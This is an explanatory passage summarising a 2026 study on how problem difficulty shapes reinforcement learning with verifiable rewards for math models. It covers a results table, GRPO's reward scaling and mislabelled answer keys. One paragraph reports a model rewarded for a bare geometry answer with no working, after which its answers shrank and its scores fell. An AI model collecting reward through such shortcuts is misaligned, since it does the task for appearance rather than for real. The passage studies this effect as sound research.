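For problems with checkable answers, a model's success rate is a natural measure of difficulty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) samples eight answers to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and counts how many are correct. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Unlike AUM, this measure uses neither logits nor the history of training. It is also noisy, since a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts.

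The study then trained three models on different groups of problems. The table gives the average score, in per cent, on five mathematics tests.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Easy (all eight correct) | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Medium | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Hard (none correct) | 31.9 | 35.4 | 19.7 |

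The paper defines the medium group in two ways. The main text includes every problem the model solves at least once in eight attempts, while the appendix excludes those it solves every time. Under either definition, the problems the model never solved helped least, and training on them alone left two of the three models worse than before training. The advantage of medium problems over the full set is much less certain. One of the five tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, and a single extra correct answer there accounts for the smaller Qwen model's entire gain.

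The training method, GRPO, explains part of the pattern. It rewards an answer according to how far its score is above the average for its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all eight answers in a group are right or all are wrong, their scores don't differ and the model has nothing to learn from. Each correct answer gets a reward of 1 if four are right, but about 2.6 if it is the only one. A rare correct answer therefore has a large influence, even if the model reached it by luck.

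The study examined this by training on one problem at a time. The 1.5B model started at 64.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems. After training on one of ten easy problems, it scored between 65.0% and 68.6%. The range was 64.6% to 72.0% with medium problems and 48.0% to 71.4% with hard ones. On one harmful problem, the model had received a reward for stating the answer to a geometry question with no working. Its average answer length fell from 511 tokens to 46, and its scores fell soon afterwards.

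Some hard problems had wrong answers in the answer key. For a problem about how much Henry spent on pills over 14 days, the key gives $41, the cost for one day. The model correctly answered $574, but the checker marked it wrong. A low success rate, like a low AUM, can mean a difficult example or a bad label.

Hard problems may still be useful in another form. The study rewrote each unsolved question by hiding one of its numbers, supplying the answer and asking for the hidden number. Training on the rewritten questions gave the 1.5B model an average score of 36.9%, compared with 31.9% for the originals. (The paper's comparison implies a slightly larger gain, because its row for the original hard problems repeats the untrained model's scores.) Each problem can produce several rewritten questions, so some of the improvement may come from having more training questions.
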